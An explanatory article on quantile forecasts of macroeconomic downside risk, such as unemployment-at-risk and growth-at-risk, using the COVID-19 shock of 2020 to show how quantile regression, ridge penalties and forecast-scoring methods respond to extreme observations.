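# Quantile Forecasts of Macroeconomic Downside Risk and the COVID-19 Shock

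## What is macroeconomic downside risk, and what did COVID-19 do to the data?

Macroeconomic downside risk is the chance that a whole economy does badly, for example that output shrinks or unemployment climbs steeply. A single best-guess forecast gives little idea of this risk, so one branch of forecasting research estimates how low growth might plausibly fall or how high unemployment might plausibly rise. In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic pushed US unemployment and output far outside the range of the data on which such estimates had been based.

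### Point, density and quantile forecasts

The US unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is out of work and either looking for a job or on temporary layoff. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the rate and reports it to one decimal place. Most of the 168 monthly changes in the rate between March 2006 and February 2020 were tiny.

| Change in the unemployment rate (percentage points) | Number of months | Share |
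|---|---|---|
| Fall of 0.3 or more | 8 | 5% |
| Fall of 0.1 or 0.2 | 64 | 38% |
| No change | 42 | 25% |
| Rise of 0.1 or 0.2 | 42 | 25% |
| Rise of 0.3 | 4 | 2% |
| Rise of 0.4 or 0.5 | 8 | 5% |

Suppose someone in February 2020 wants to forecast the next change using only this table. A point forecast is a single number, and the obvious choice here is zero, which is both the median change and the mean to the nearest tenth. Most point forecasts are mean-based, meaning that the forecaster fits them by minimizing squared errors and so aims at the expected value.

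A density forecast describes the whole probability distribution. The table is a crude density forecast if its shares are treated as probabilities, such as a one-in-four chance of no change and a 5% chance of a rise of 0.4 or 0.5 points.

A quantile forecast is a level from that distribution that the outcome should stay at or below with a stated probability. Of the 168 changes, 160 (95%) were no higher than +0.3. The 95th percentile is therefore a rise of 0.3 points, and the rate should rise by more than that in about one month out of twenty. The forecast's coverage is the share of outcomes at or below the forecast level, and it should match the stated probability. A quantile forecast doesn't indicate how far the outcome will go beyond that level when it exceeds it.

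This forecast could clearly be better, because it is the same every month. Seven of the eight rises above 0.3 points came between May 2008 and May 2009, during the worst of the recession that followed the financial crisis. A forecaster who had noticed the trouble in 2008 would have wanted a higher line that year and a lower one in a year like 2017. Such a forecaster wants a conditional quantile, which is the level that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability, given what is known on the day of the forecast. The usual tool is quantile regression, which relates a chosen quantile of an outcome, instead of its mean, to predictors such as credit conditions or recent unemployment.

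### Why the bad tail matters

Two economies can have the same expected growth but very different prospects. Suppose one has an equal chance of growing by 1% or 3% next year, while the other has a 90% chance of growing by 2.5% and a 10% chance of shrinking by 2.5%. Expected growth is 2% in both. A central bank that looked only at the mean would treat them alike, although the 5th percentile is growth of 1% in the first and a contraction of 2.5% in the second.

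The difference matters to policymakers because the damage from a recession tends to grow faster than the recession does. A slightly weak year reduces incomes, but a deep slump can also bankrupt firms, weaken the banks that lent to them and leave people out of work for so long that they struggle to return. Some remedies also have to be in place beforehand. For example, a regulator cannot easily ask banks to build up capital once they are losing money. For such decisions, a modest chance of disaster can matter more than a small shift in the average outcome.

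Downside risk lies in the lower or upper tail of the forecast distribution, depending on the variable. More growth is normally good, so growth-at-risk is a low quantile, usually the 5th percentile, of the forecast distribution of GDP growth. Since the danger with unemployment is that it rises, unemployment-at-risk is a high quantile, such as the 90th or 95th percentile, of the forecast distribution of the unemployment rate or its change.

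### What a forecaster could have known

A fair test of a forecast must be out of sample, meaning that the model is estimated only on observations from before the forecast date. A model estimated on data that include April 2020 may fit that month fairly well, but no one could have used it to forecast in March. The +0.3 line above uses data up to February 2020, so any comparison with later months is out of sample.

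It is still slightly unfair, because the table uses today's figures rather than real-time data, the figures as they stood on the forecast date. Statistical agencies revise their data as late reports arrive and as they re-estimate seasonal patterns. The difference is small for the unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revisions to seasonally adjusted national household survey labor force series* (2021) shows that the rates for three months of 2020 were revised by a tenth of a percentage point, and explains that each year's figures generally go through five annual revisions before they are final. The rate for January 2020 was first published as 3.6%, was revised to 3.5% a year later and is now 3.6% again.

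Output data are revised more than unemployment data. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, first estimated that GDP fell at an annual rate of 32.9% in the second quarter of 2020. It revised the figure to 31.7% a month later, in *Gross Domestic Product, Second Quarter 2020 (Second Estimate)* (2020), and to 31.4% in the third estimate. The total revision of 1.5 points is trivial beside that collapse, but in an ordinary quarter it could be the difference between decent growth and near stagnation. Testing on revised data can therefore overstate a model's accuracy more for growth forecasts than for unemployment forecasts.

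### The shock of 2020

The unemployment rate was 3.5% in February 2020 and 4.4% in March. That 0.9-point rise was already nearly twice the largest in the table. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2020) reported a rate of 14.7% for April, up 10.3 points. Both the rate and the monthly increase were the highest since the series began in January 1948. Payrolls shrank by 20.5 million jobs. The April rise in unemployment was more than thirty times the +0.3 line.

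Even this figure was probably too low. Interviewers recorded many people as employed but absent from work when they should have counted them as on temporary layoff. Smith, Edwards and Duong (2021), in *Unemployment rises in 2020, as the country battles the COVID-19 pandemic*, put the April rate at 19.5% if all the workers recorded as absent in this way are counted as unemployed. They treat this as an upper bound because some of them, such as owners of closed businesses, were classified correctly. The survey's response rate also fell to 70% in April, from an average of 83% in the year before the pandemic.

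The Bureau of Labor Statistics had to fix its own statistical models. Until April, it had seasonally adjusted most of its household series with multiplicative factors, which scale the correction to the level of the series. When a series suddenly multiplies, so does the correction, even if the true seasonal pattern hasn't changed. The bureau then switched the vast majority of series to additive factors, which do not depend on the level.

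GDP fell and recovered abruptly in 2020. It shrank at an annual rate of 5.0% in the first quarter and 31.4% in the second, then grew at a rate of 33.4% in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP and the Economy* (2021). An annual rate is the change that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Without that scaling, output fell by about 9% in the second quarter and rose by about 7.5% in the third, which left it roughly 2% below its first-quarter level. For 2020 as a whole, GDP fell 3.5%, after growing 2.2% in 2019, according to the same publication.

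The speed of the rebound was as unusual as the fall. Smith and colleagues report that unemployment averaged 13.0% in the second quarter, 8.8% in the third and 6.7% in the fourth. The monthly rate dropped by 2.2 points in June alone, several times the largest drop of the previous fourteen years, so the months after April were also extreme observations, but in the opposite direction. The rate was back at 3.5% by July 2022, 27 months after its peak. After the financial crisis, it peaked at 10.0% in October 2009 and took almost six years to return to its December 2007 level of 5.0%. The rate was 4.1% in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

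### Forecasting in April 2020

Forecasters knew by early April 2020 that their usual methods would not work. The Chicago Fed's *Predicting the Unemployment Rate in a Time of Coronavirus*, published on 7 April, explains that ordinary forecasts work because unemployment changes little from month to month and its relationships with GDP and employment are mostly stable. Apart from two weekly counts of new unemployment insurance claims, the data then available predated the stay-at-home orders.

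The Chicago projection still relied partly on past data, since it combined those claims with their historical relationship to unemployment. For the months ahead, it used assumptions based on the worst of the 2009 slump. One version gave 11.0% for April and another gave 14.9%, very close to the figure published a month later. But both had unemployment rising further, to between 15.2% and 19.2% in June, when the first published figure was 11.1%. Even a more optimistic variant, in which claims subsided quickly, gave 13.8% for June. The claims data showed the size of the jump but not how quickly it would reverse.

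In *Unemployment Paths in a Pandemic Economy*, Petrosky-Nadeau and Valletta (2020) of the San Francisco Fed projected unemployment from the monthly flows of people into and out of it. Their initial figure for April was 19.0%, far above the official rate but near the 19.5% that includes the misclassified workers. For later months, they gave scenarios instead of a single forecast because they judged that history offered little guidance on how fast firms would rehire. In one scenario, unemployment stayed in double digits into early 2021, and in another it was close to its pre-virus level by the end of 2020.

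Policymakers disagreed with one another to a similar degree. In December 2019, Federal Reserve officials' individual projections for unemployment in 2021 ranged from 3.3% to 4.0%. By June 2020, they ranged from 4.5% to 12.0%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020). The range of these point forecasts is not a density forecast, because each official may also have been uncertain about their own projection. Unemployment averaged 4.2% in the last quarter of 2021, below the lowest June projection.

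### Warning before the shock and usability after it

A model of downside risk could have been useful in two separate ways around the COVID-19 shock. First, its forecasts from January or February 2020 could have given warning by putting the upper quantile of unemployment, or the lower quantile of growth, at an unusually bad level for the spring. Second, the same model could still have produced sensible forecasts when run in June 2020 or in 2021. A model can fail to give warning and still be usable later, because predictors that track credit and spending may contain no information about a new virus but remain a decent guide to the economy a year later.

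Extreme data can spoil a model's later forecasts in two ways. First, when the forecaster re-estimates the model, a few enormous observations may dominate the result and change the relationships estimated from decades of calmer data. Second, the latest figures are inputs to the forecast, so they can distort it even if the model is not re-estimated. For example, a rule estimated before the pandemic and then left alone might forecast next month's change in the unemployment rate as a third of this month's change. In ordinary times, this would move the forecast by less than a tenth of a point. After April's 10.3-point rise, it would have predicted a further rise of 3.4 points in May, when the rate in fact fell by more than a point.

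*Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19* (Ng, 2021) shows how large the disturbance was in a broad set of data. Economists often condense more than a hundred monthly series into a few common factors, and the main one mostly tracks real activity such as production and employment. Without adjustment for the pandemic, that factor would have been 19 standard deviations from its average in March 2020, compared with four in the 2008 crisis. The corresponding financial factor reached about the same value as in October 2008 and a milder one than in October 1987. So in the spring of 2020 the outcomes that forecasters wanted to predict were outside the historical range, while financial markets, a common source of predictors for tail risk, were in a state that had occurred before.

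### Stability and informativeness

A usable forecast is both stable and informative, though a forecast can be one without the other. A stable forecast does not swing wildly when new data arrive. It should move when risks change, but a 95th percentile that jumps several points one month and plunges the next is of little use. An informative forecast scores better than a constant on pinball loss, the standard score for quantiles, and has the right coverage, so that outcomes exceed a 95th percentile about 5% of the time.

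The +0.3 line shows why these need separate checks. It is perfectly stable because it never moves. In the 34 months from March 2020 to December 2022, the unemployment rate rose by more than 0.3 points only twice, in March and April 2020. That is 6% of the months, close to the intended 5%. But the line was no higher in February 2020 than in the quietest month of 2017, and it was ten points too low in April 2020. Because it is a constant, it also cannot improve on a constant forecast. An unstable forecast can be just as uninformative. A model that put the 95th percentile at +5 points throughout the summer of 2020 would have recorded no misses, even though unemployment was falling in those months.

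## Why does an extreme month move a mean forecast more than a quantile forecast?

An average depends on the size of every observation, while a quantile depends mainly on how many observations lie on each side of it. A single month like April 2020, when the US unemployment rate rose by 10.4 percentage points in the revised data (10.3 as first reported), can therefore shift an average noticeably but usually moves a quantile very little. Quantile regression extends only part of this advantage to forecasts that use predictors. An extreme month enters the data first as an outcome and a month later as a predictor of the next outcome, and quantile regression limits the influence of extreme outcomes but not of extreme predictors.

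### Pinball loss

To fit a quantile, a forecaster looks for the level with the lowest total pinball loss. Let q be the forecast, y the outcome and τ (the Greek letter tau) the stated probability. The loss is

τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the forecast, and

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below.

For a 95th percentile, τ is 0.95. An outcome one point above the forecast adds 0.95 to the loss, and an outcome one point below adds 0.05. Because a forecast that is too low adds nineteen times as much loss as one that is too high by the same amount, the best forecast is a level that few outcomes exceed. When τ is 0.5, errors of the same size add the same loss in either direction, and the best forecast is the median.

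The 168 monthly changes in unemployment from March 2006 to February 2020 show why the loss is lowest exactly at the quantile. Suppose the forecast moves up from +0.2 to +0.3. Unemployment rose by 0.3 or more in 12 of the months, and the loss for each of them falls by 0.95 × 0.1, or 1.14 in total. The loss for each of the other 156 months rises by 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.78 in total, so the move reduces the overall loss. Moving further to +0.4 would increase it, because the loss would fall by 0.76 over the eight months with larger rises and rise by 0.80 over the other 160. The loss is therefore lowest at +0.3, which is also the 95th percentile found by counting.

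Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, gives the general argument. If F(q) is the share of outcomes at or below q, a small increase in q changes the average loss in proportion to F(q) − τ. The loss therefore falls while F(q) is below τ and rises once F(q) is above it. The distance of the outcomes from q does not affect where the minimum lies. If F(q) equals τ over an interval, every level in the interval has the same loss, and statisticians by convention take the lowest.

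Under squared loss, (y − q)², a small increase in q instead changes the loss from each outcome in proportion to its error, so an outcome ten points away has a hundred times the influence of one a tenth of a point away. The total loss is lowest when q is the mean, where the errors sum to zero.

### One extreme month in 100, and in 20

Suppose that 99 monthly changes average zero and the hundredth is April 2020's rise of 10.4 points. The mean rises by 10.4/100, or about 0.1 points. That is as large as many of the monthly changes being forecast, and the error would recur in every later forecast.

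The median of the original 99 changes is the 50th when they are ranked from smallest to largest. With April added at the top, the median of all 100 is anywhere from the 50th value to the 51st. The 95th percentile was the 95th value and is now anywhere from the 95th to the 96th. Each moves by at most one rank, which often makes no difference because many months have the same change to one decimal place. Both quantiles would be the same if unemployment had risen by 2 points in April, or by 50.

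Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad values that can push an estimate towards infinity. Fox and Weisberg (2018) explain in *Robust Regression in R* that a single bad value is enough for the mean, while the median tolerates up to half. The 95th percentile resists falls better than rises. In a sample of 100 months, it can withstand five enormous rises but not six, whereas it would take 95 enormous falls to drag it down. The steep declines in unemployment after April 2020 were therefore even less likely to distort it than April's rise.

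In a small sample, one extreme month can move an upper quantile a lot. In a sample of 20 months that includes April 2020 and has a second-largest change of +0.3, exactly 95% of the changes are at or below +0.3. Every value from 0.3 to April's 10.4 therefore minimizes the pinball loss for the 95th percentile. The convention of taking the lowest gives 0.3, while Excel's two percentile functions, which interpolate differently, give about 0.8 and 9.9. With only 19 months, April's value is the only one that minimizes the loss, so it is the 95th percentile. Small samples are common in macroeconomics, where five years of quarterly data amount to 20 observations.

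### A separate line for each quantile

So far the forecast has been a constant. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, showed that the same minimization works when the forecast depends on predictors. With one predictor x, the model is

conditional quantile of y = a + b × x,

and the forecaster chooses the intercept a and the slope b that minimize the sum of pinball losses. Each quantile has its own a and b. The median version was already old, since Boscovich had proposed a form of it in the eighteenth century, but Koenker knows of no one before the 1970s who had thought of fitting other quantiles in this way.

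The slope at a given quantile is how much that quantile changes when the predictor rises by one unit. Koenker illustrates this in *Quantile Regression in R* with the budgets of 235 working-class Belgian households from the nineteenth century. For each extra franc of income, the 5th percentile of food spending rises by 0.34 francs, the median by 0.56 and the 95th percentile by 0.71. Richer households spent more on food, and their food spending also varied more. A regression for the mean has only one slope and would miss this increase in variation.

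Cook and Doh, economists at the Kansas City Fed, used the same kind of model in 2019 to forecast the change in US unemployment over the following one to three years. Their predictors were two summaries of labour market conditions, credit growth, a corporate bond spread and inflation. If credit conditions matter more for the worst outcomes than for typical ones, the coefficients on credit conditions will be larger at the 95th percentile than at the median.

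The fitted line still splits the data in roughly the right proportions. With 100 months and two coefficients, between 93 and 95 outcomes lie strictly below a 95th-percentile line, barring unusual ties. Each month contributes its predictor value times a weight of τ if the outcome is above the line and τ − 1 if it is below. At the best line, these contributions cancel out, apart from the few points exactly on it.

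The weight depends only on which side of the line an outcome is, so an outcome can move further from the line without changing it. Suppose a model estimated on data through April 2020 puts its 95th-percentile line for that month at +0.6 points. Unemployment actually rose by 10.4 points, but the estimated intercept and slope would have been the same if it had risen by 0.7.

Least squares has no such limit. Suppose a rule forecasts next month's change in unemployment as b times this month's change. Least squares multiplies each month's predictor by its outcome, adds up these products, and divides by the sum of the squared predictors to get b. If the two sums are 1.5 and 5 before the pandemic, b is 0.3. (The 5 is in line with the 168 changes above, but the 1.5 is invented.) For April 2020, the predictor is March's rise of 0.9 and the outcome is 10.4. This month adds 9.4 to the first sum and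 0.8 to the second, which raises b to 1.9.

The effect is less dramatic in the Belgian data, where two households with relatively low food spending tilt the least-squares line enough that its intercept is above those of all the quantile lines Koenker plots, from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

This resistance makes median regression less precise than least squares in calm times. When errors follow a normal distribution, large ones are rare and their exact size is useful information, which median regression ignores. Fox and Weisberg show that the standard errors of its coefficients are then about a quarter larger than those of least squares.

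### Extreme predictors

*Measurement Errors as Bad Leverage Points* (2018) distinguishes vertical outliers, whose outcomes are extreme, from leverage points, whose predictors are extreme. A good leverage point lies close to the line implied by the rest of the data, and a bad one lies far from it. April 2020 was mainly a vertical outlier, with unemployment rising by 10.4 points. In May, that rise became the predictor and unemployment fell by 1.6 points, so May was a bad leverage point for a rule that predicts continued increases.

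Quantile regression limits the influence of April 2020 but not that of May, because each month's contribution includes its predictor at full size. For example, when median regression fits the rule with no intercept, the slope is a weighted median of the ratios of outcome to predictor, and each month's weight is the absolute size of its predictor. April's ratio of 11.6 is extreme, but its weight is only 0.9, and how extreme a value is doesn't affect a median. May's weight is 10.4, around half the combined weight of the 168 earlier months, so it pulls the slope towards May's ratio of −0.15.

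Least squares does even worse because it weights months by the square of the predictor. In the example above, adding May changes b from 1.9 to −0.05, so the rule goes from predicting that unemployment increases will nearly double to predicting almost no change, whatever the predictor's value.

Adrover, Maronna and Yohai (2004), in *Robust regression quantiles*, warn that Bassett and Koenker's estimator may not be robust to leverage points and propose alternatives that are. The danger depends on how extreme the predictor values are and how many such observations there are. Fox and Weisberg simulated 100 good observations and added a cluster of bad ones whose predictor values were only moderately high. With 20 or 30 bad points, median regression stayed fairly close to the right line, but with 75 it did no better than least squares. More resistant estimators often give too little weight to good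 leverage points as well. That is a loss for macroeconomic forecasters, because a severe recession that follows the usual pattern is a good leverage point and probably the most informative episode in the sample.

The extreme month is also an input to the next forecast, which would be a problem even if the coefficients were perfect. With a fixed slope of 0.3, April's rise adds about 3.1 points to the forecast for May, whether the forecaster estimated the slope by minimizing squared errors or pinball loss, because the loss function only affects estimation.

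A forecaster can separate the effect of the extreme input from the effect of the changed coefficients by running the model twice, once with the coefficients frozen at their February 2020 values and once with re-estimated coefficients. In the least-squares example, the frozen model predicts a rise of 3.1 points for May, while the model re-estimated with April's data predicts more than 19 because the inflated slope multiplies the extreme input. About 3 points of the larger forecast come from the input alone, and the rest arises because the slope also changed. Switching to pinball loss would prevent most of the increase caused by the slope change, but it would not reduce the part that comes from the input alone.

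### What a ridge penalty changes

The ridge penalty is a charge on large coefficients. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, whose quantile forecasts of unemployment remained plausible after the outbreak, add it to the pinball loss. In its simplest linear form, their method minimizes

sum of pinball losses + λ × sum of squared slopes.

λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the result is ordinary quantile regression, which overfits badly with the 130 predictors in the data. As λ grows without limit, all slopes shrink to zero and the forecast becomes the unconditional quantile, a constant like the +0.3 line. Chi and colleagues choose a value in between by testing which one forecasts best in a period they did not use to estimate the coefficients.

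The penalty makes coefficients more stable, especially with pinball loss. In the one-predictor rule with squared loss, a penalty of λ = 5 halves the pre-pandemic slope from 0.3 to 0.15. Adding April 2020 still raises it to about 1.0, and a larger rise in unemployment would have raised it further. With pinball loss and the same λ, adding April can change the slope of the median line by at most 0.045, however large the rise in unemployment. This limit is half the predictor's April value of 0.9, divided by 2λ. In May the predictor is 10.4 and the limit is 0.52, so the penalty reduces the effect of a bad leverage point much less than that of an extreme outcome.

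The penalty also shrinks a predictor's coefficient less when that predictor suddenly becomes more volatile. *Horseshoe Prior Bayesian Quantile Regression* (Kohns and Szendrei, 2021) studies a more elaborate form of shrinkage, in which the final coefficient is approximately (1 − κ) times the unpenalized one, and the shrinkage factor κ (kappa) falls as the predictor's variance rises. The simple rule with squared loss behaves in the same way. The penalty of 5 keeps half of the unpenalized slope before the pandemic, but 96% of it once the data include April's rise as a predictor. Forecasters can avoid this by rescaling each predictor to a variance of one whenever they re-estimate. However, the extreme month then enlarges the unit of measurement, so ordinary changes become very small in that unit and the penalty mutes their effect.

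The penalty affects extreme inputs only indirectly. If it cuts a slope from 0.3 to 0.15, a 10.4-point rise adds 1.6 points to the next forecast instead of 3.1. But it also halves the response to an ordinary change of 0.2 points, which may have been a useful signal. No finite penalty caps the response, and an infinite one makes the forecast perfectly stable but uninformative.

With many predictors, ridge also tends to spread the weight across those that move together, so a single faulty or unusual series has little effect on the forecast. This helped less in the spring of 2020, because production, employment and spending all collapsed at once. Ng's common factor was far outside its usual range, so averaging over many predictors would still have left an extreme input.

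### Imprecise tails and crossing lines

Quantile regression is often imprecise in the tails, even without outliers. For a single quantile, the standard error is approximately

√(τ(1 − τ)) / (f × √n),

where n is the number of observations and f is the density of outcomes at the quantile, meaning how tightly they cluster there. *Quantile Regression*, a chapter in Bruce Hansen's econometrics textbook, gives the regression version and points out that the observations near the line are the ones that determine where it goes. The top of the fraction is actually smaller at the 95th percentile than at the median, but the density usually falls by more. With a normal distribution, the standard error of the median is 1.25 times that of the mean, and the standard error of the 95th percentile is 2.1 times as large. To estimate the 95th percentile as precisely as the mean, a forecaster would need more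 than four times as much data. Unemployment has a long upper tail, where large increases are few and far apart, so the real disadvantage is probably greater.

Slope estimates in the tail are also imprecise. In the Kansas City Fed study, a version with only the two labour market indicators had coefficients that changed abruptly between the 87th and 91st percentiles. The economy is unlikely to work so differently at two such similar levels of risk. Adding inflation and credit variables made the estimates of the upper quantiles more stable. Kohns and Szendrei found in simulations that when many predictors matter at once, it takes a lot of data to estimate how each one's effect differs between quantiles. This imprecision is another reason for shrinkage, since a penalty can reduce the noise in a tail slope even when no month is extreme.

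Separately fitted quantile lines can also give contradictory forecasts. The true 95th percentile can never be below the median, but two straight lines with different slopes must cross somewhere. Suppose the median line for next month's change in unemployment is 0.30x and the 95th-percentile line is 0.3 + 0.25x, where x is this month's change. For an ordinary x of 0.2, the forecasts are 0.06 and 0.35. The lines cross at x = 6, far outside the pre-2020 data, so a forecaster in 2019 would have had no reason to worry about it. At x = 10.4, the median forecast is 3.1, which is above the 95th-percentile forecast of 2.9.

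Hansen suggests four remedies. The forecaster can change the specification, for example by taking logarithms or letting the line bend; exclude the region where the lines cross, if it contains few observations; impose the correct order during estimation; or sort the forecasts afterwards. He recommends trying a better specification first. Excluding the region doesn't help when the forecast has to come from inside it, as in May 2020. Sorting is simple and always restores the order, but here it only swaps the two numbers. The median becomes 2.9 and the 95th percentile 3.1, both still far too high for a month in which unemployment fell by 1.6 points.

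## How is a tail forecast scored?

Nobody observes the true conditional quantile, even after the event. In a single month, a forecaster sees only whether the outcome was above or below the forecast, and by how much. Judging a quantile forecast therefore requires its whole record, either to check its coverage or to average a loss. Evidence about the tails builds up slowly, and a month like April 2020 can dominate the average loss.

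### Coverage

In 300 months, outcomes should exceed a correct forecast of the 95th percentile about 15 times, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4. The standard coverage test, which Kupiec proposed in 1995, rejects a forecast if the count is too far from 15 to be explained by chance. At the 5% significance level, counts from 9 to 22 pass. A forecast with a true exceedance rate of 7% instead of 5% would still pass more than half the time.

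Quarterly data contain even less information. In 70 quarters, growth should fall below a correctly forecast 5th percentile only three or four times. Forecasts of growth over the next year also overlap, so a single recession can cause several misses in a row.

A constant forecast can have the right coverage without showing when risk is high. For example, nearly all of the +0.3 line's pre-pandemic misses came in 2008 and 2009. Christoffersen's 1998 test accounts for such clusters by also checking whether a miss is more likely after another miss.

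Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle test a stricter property, autocalibration, in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023). Among the months when the forecast was +0.5, for example, 95% of outcomes should be at or below +0.5, and the same should hold for every other forecast value. They fit a quantile regression of outcomes on forecasts, which should have an intercept of zero and a slope of one. In stock market data, they found forecasts that understated risk in calm periods and overstated it in stressful ones, errors that can cancel out when coverage is measured over the whole sample.

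A constant forecast with the right coverage also passes this test, because it has only one forecast value to check. An extended version adds other predictors to the regression and can detect a forecast that ignores them. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023), in *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage an application to Growth-at-Risk*, use a similar idea to rank models by how far their coverage strays from the stated rate, given the predictors from all the models.

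### Average pinball loss

Pinball loss rewards timing as well as calibration. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) shows how to separate the two:

average loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the loss of the best constant forecast, chosen with hindsight. Miscalibration is the loss the forecaster could remove by recalibrating the forecasts, for example by shifting them all up. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on the constant. A forecast beats the constant only if its discrimination is greater than its miscalibration.

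*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) applies this to daily forecasts of the 1st percentile of S&P 500 futures returns from 2008 to 2021. The uncertainty term is 5.58 for all three methods.

| Method | Average loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using prices within the day | 4.02 | 0.27 | 1.83 |
| Standard volatility model (GARCH) | 4.09 | 0.15 | 1.64 |
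| 1st percentile of the last 250 days | 5.11 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

The 250-day percentile was the only forecast that passed a test of autocalibration, but it had the highest loss. It beat the constant by 8%, while the model using intraday prices beat it by 28%. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that bank regulators, who rely heavily on calibration tests, could reject the best forecast and accept one that responds slowly to a crisis.

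Forecasts can also do worse than a constant. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) examines the Bank of England's inflation forecasts. Four to six quarters ahead, the upper quantiles were so miscalibrated that the unconditional quantile would have had a lower loss.

The best constant in hindsight is a slightly unfair benchmark, since no forecaster could have known it at the time. Chi and colleagues instead use an unconditional quantile that they re-estimate over time from earlier data.

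### How one month dominates

If the 95th-percentile forecast for the monthly change in unemployment is +0.3 points, the pinball loss in a month with no change is 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015. In April 2020, when unemployment rose by 10.4 points, the loss is 0.95 × 10.1, or about 9.6. That is as much as 640 months with no change, and more than twice the total for the 168 months before the pandemic.

Squared error varies more between months. For the same forecast, it is 0.09 in the month with no change in unemployment and 102 in April, about 1,100 times as much. A mean forecast would normally be closer to zero. If it were exactly zero, the squared error would be 108 in April and 0.01 in a month when unemployment changes by a tenth of a point.

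Pinball loss limits how far an extreme outcome can move a fitted line, but that outcome can still dominate the average loss. Pinball loss does give some protection when comparing two models. Raising the quantile forecast by 0.1 in every month lowers the loss by 0.095 in April, however large April's rise was, and adds 0.005 in each month with no change, so nineteen such months cancel the improvement. Raising a mean forecast from zero to 0.1 lowers April's squared error by 2.07, and cancelling that takes 207 months with no change. A ranking by squared error is therefore much more likely to depend on one month.

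### Scoring a whole distribution

The usual score for a density forecast is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles. To emphasize a tail, researchers give each quantile level τ a weight. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2026) uses (1 − τ)² for the left tail and τ² for the right. *Modeling tail risks of inflation using unobserved component quantile regressions* (2021) also uses weights for the centre, τ(1 − τ), and for both tails at once, (2τ − 1)².

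These weights are less selective than their names suggest. The left-tail version gives the 5th percentile a weight of 0.90 and the median 0.25, but pinball loss is usually larger at the median. For a correct forecast of a normally distributed outcome, it is nearly four times as large. In that case, the median adds slightly more to the left-tail score than the 5th percentile does, so a model can improve this score without forecasting the left tail any better.

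The threshold-weighted CRPS instead weights levels of the outcome, such as all growth rates below zero. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes it as the generally preferred version for extreme events.

Another common measure is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. It can penalize an extreme month even more than squared error does. Under a normal forecast with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 points, April 2020 is 52 standard deviations from the mean and has a log score of about 1,351, compared with −0.7 for a month with no change.

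The probability integral transform checks the calibration of the whole distribution. For each month, the forecaster records the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the actual one. If the forecasts are correct, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them above 0.9. The transform is a poor measure of the size of a miss. Under the normal forecast above, rises of 2 points and 10.4 points would both be recorded as almost exactly 1.

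A calibration check can also fail to detect that a forecast leaves out useful information. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated outcomes combining a predictable signal with larger unpredictable noise. A forecaster who ignored the signal and always gave the long-run distribution was perfectly calibrated by this check, but had a worse CRPS (0.57) than one who knew the signal (0.46). Since each measure has gaps, it makes sense to use several, as *Decoupling Shrinkage and Selection for the Bayesian Quantile Regression* (2021) does for GDP growth with the CRPS, a left-tail version of it, the log score and the probability integral transform.

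### Tests of equal accuracy

One model can score better than another by luck. The Diebold–Mariano test takes the difference between the two models' scores in each period and divides the average difference by its standard error, which is usually adjusted for correlation over time. A result beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level.

A large difference in one month is not enough to make the average difference between two models statistically significant. If their scores differ by D in one month out of n and are otherwise identical, the average difference is D/n and its standard error is about the same, so the test statistic is about 1 however large D is. Such a month also inflates the standard error, which can keep a small but steady advantage in the other months from being significant. A finding of "no significant difference" in a sample that includes 2020 is therefore weak evidence that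 two models are equally good.

Concentrating on the tail can weaken the test. Lerch and colleagues simulated samples with about five observations in the tail. When the tail was extreme, tests using tail-weighted scores were much less likely to detect a wrong distribution than a test using the ordinary log score.

Model rankings are often fragile. *Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting* (2026) compares forecasts of the 2.5th percentile of returns on eight stock indices. For four of them, the best model in the COVID period was not the best over the full period. But the tests did little to separate the models. Over the full period, five models remained candidates for the best in at least seven of the indices.

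### With and without 2020

Suppose a constant forecast has a total pinball loss of 4 over fourteen ordinary years and 9.6 in April 2020. A model that is 20% better in the ordinary years but no better in April reduces the total by only 6%, from 13.6 to 12.8, so including 2020 hides most of its advantage. Including that year can also make a bad model look good. If its forecast happened to be two points higher than the constant in April, it would save 1.9, nearly half the constant's loss in all the other years.

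Excluding 2020 removes the event for which downside-risk forecasts are most needed, and it favours models that never give a warning. It also removes the aftermath, when a model may have become unstable. Even if those months are included, the average loss may not reveal much instability. A 95th-percentile forecast of a 5-point rise in unemployment for May 2020, when it fell by 1.6 points, has a loss of only 0.33. The months after April need a separate score, and the forecasts themselves need to be examined.

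Scoring only the extreme months would be worse. A simulation by Lerch and colleagues included an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every forecast of the forecaster who knew the signal. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the informed forecaster. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12, because always predicting extremes does well when only extremes are scored. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect to be judged this way have an incentive to exaggerate. The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids the problem because it counts every case, including false alarms, and in the simulation it again ranked the extremist last.

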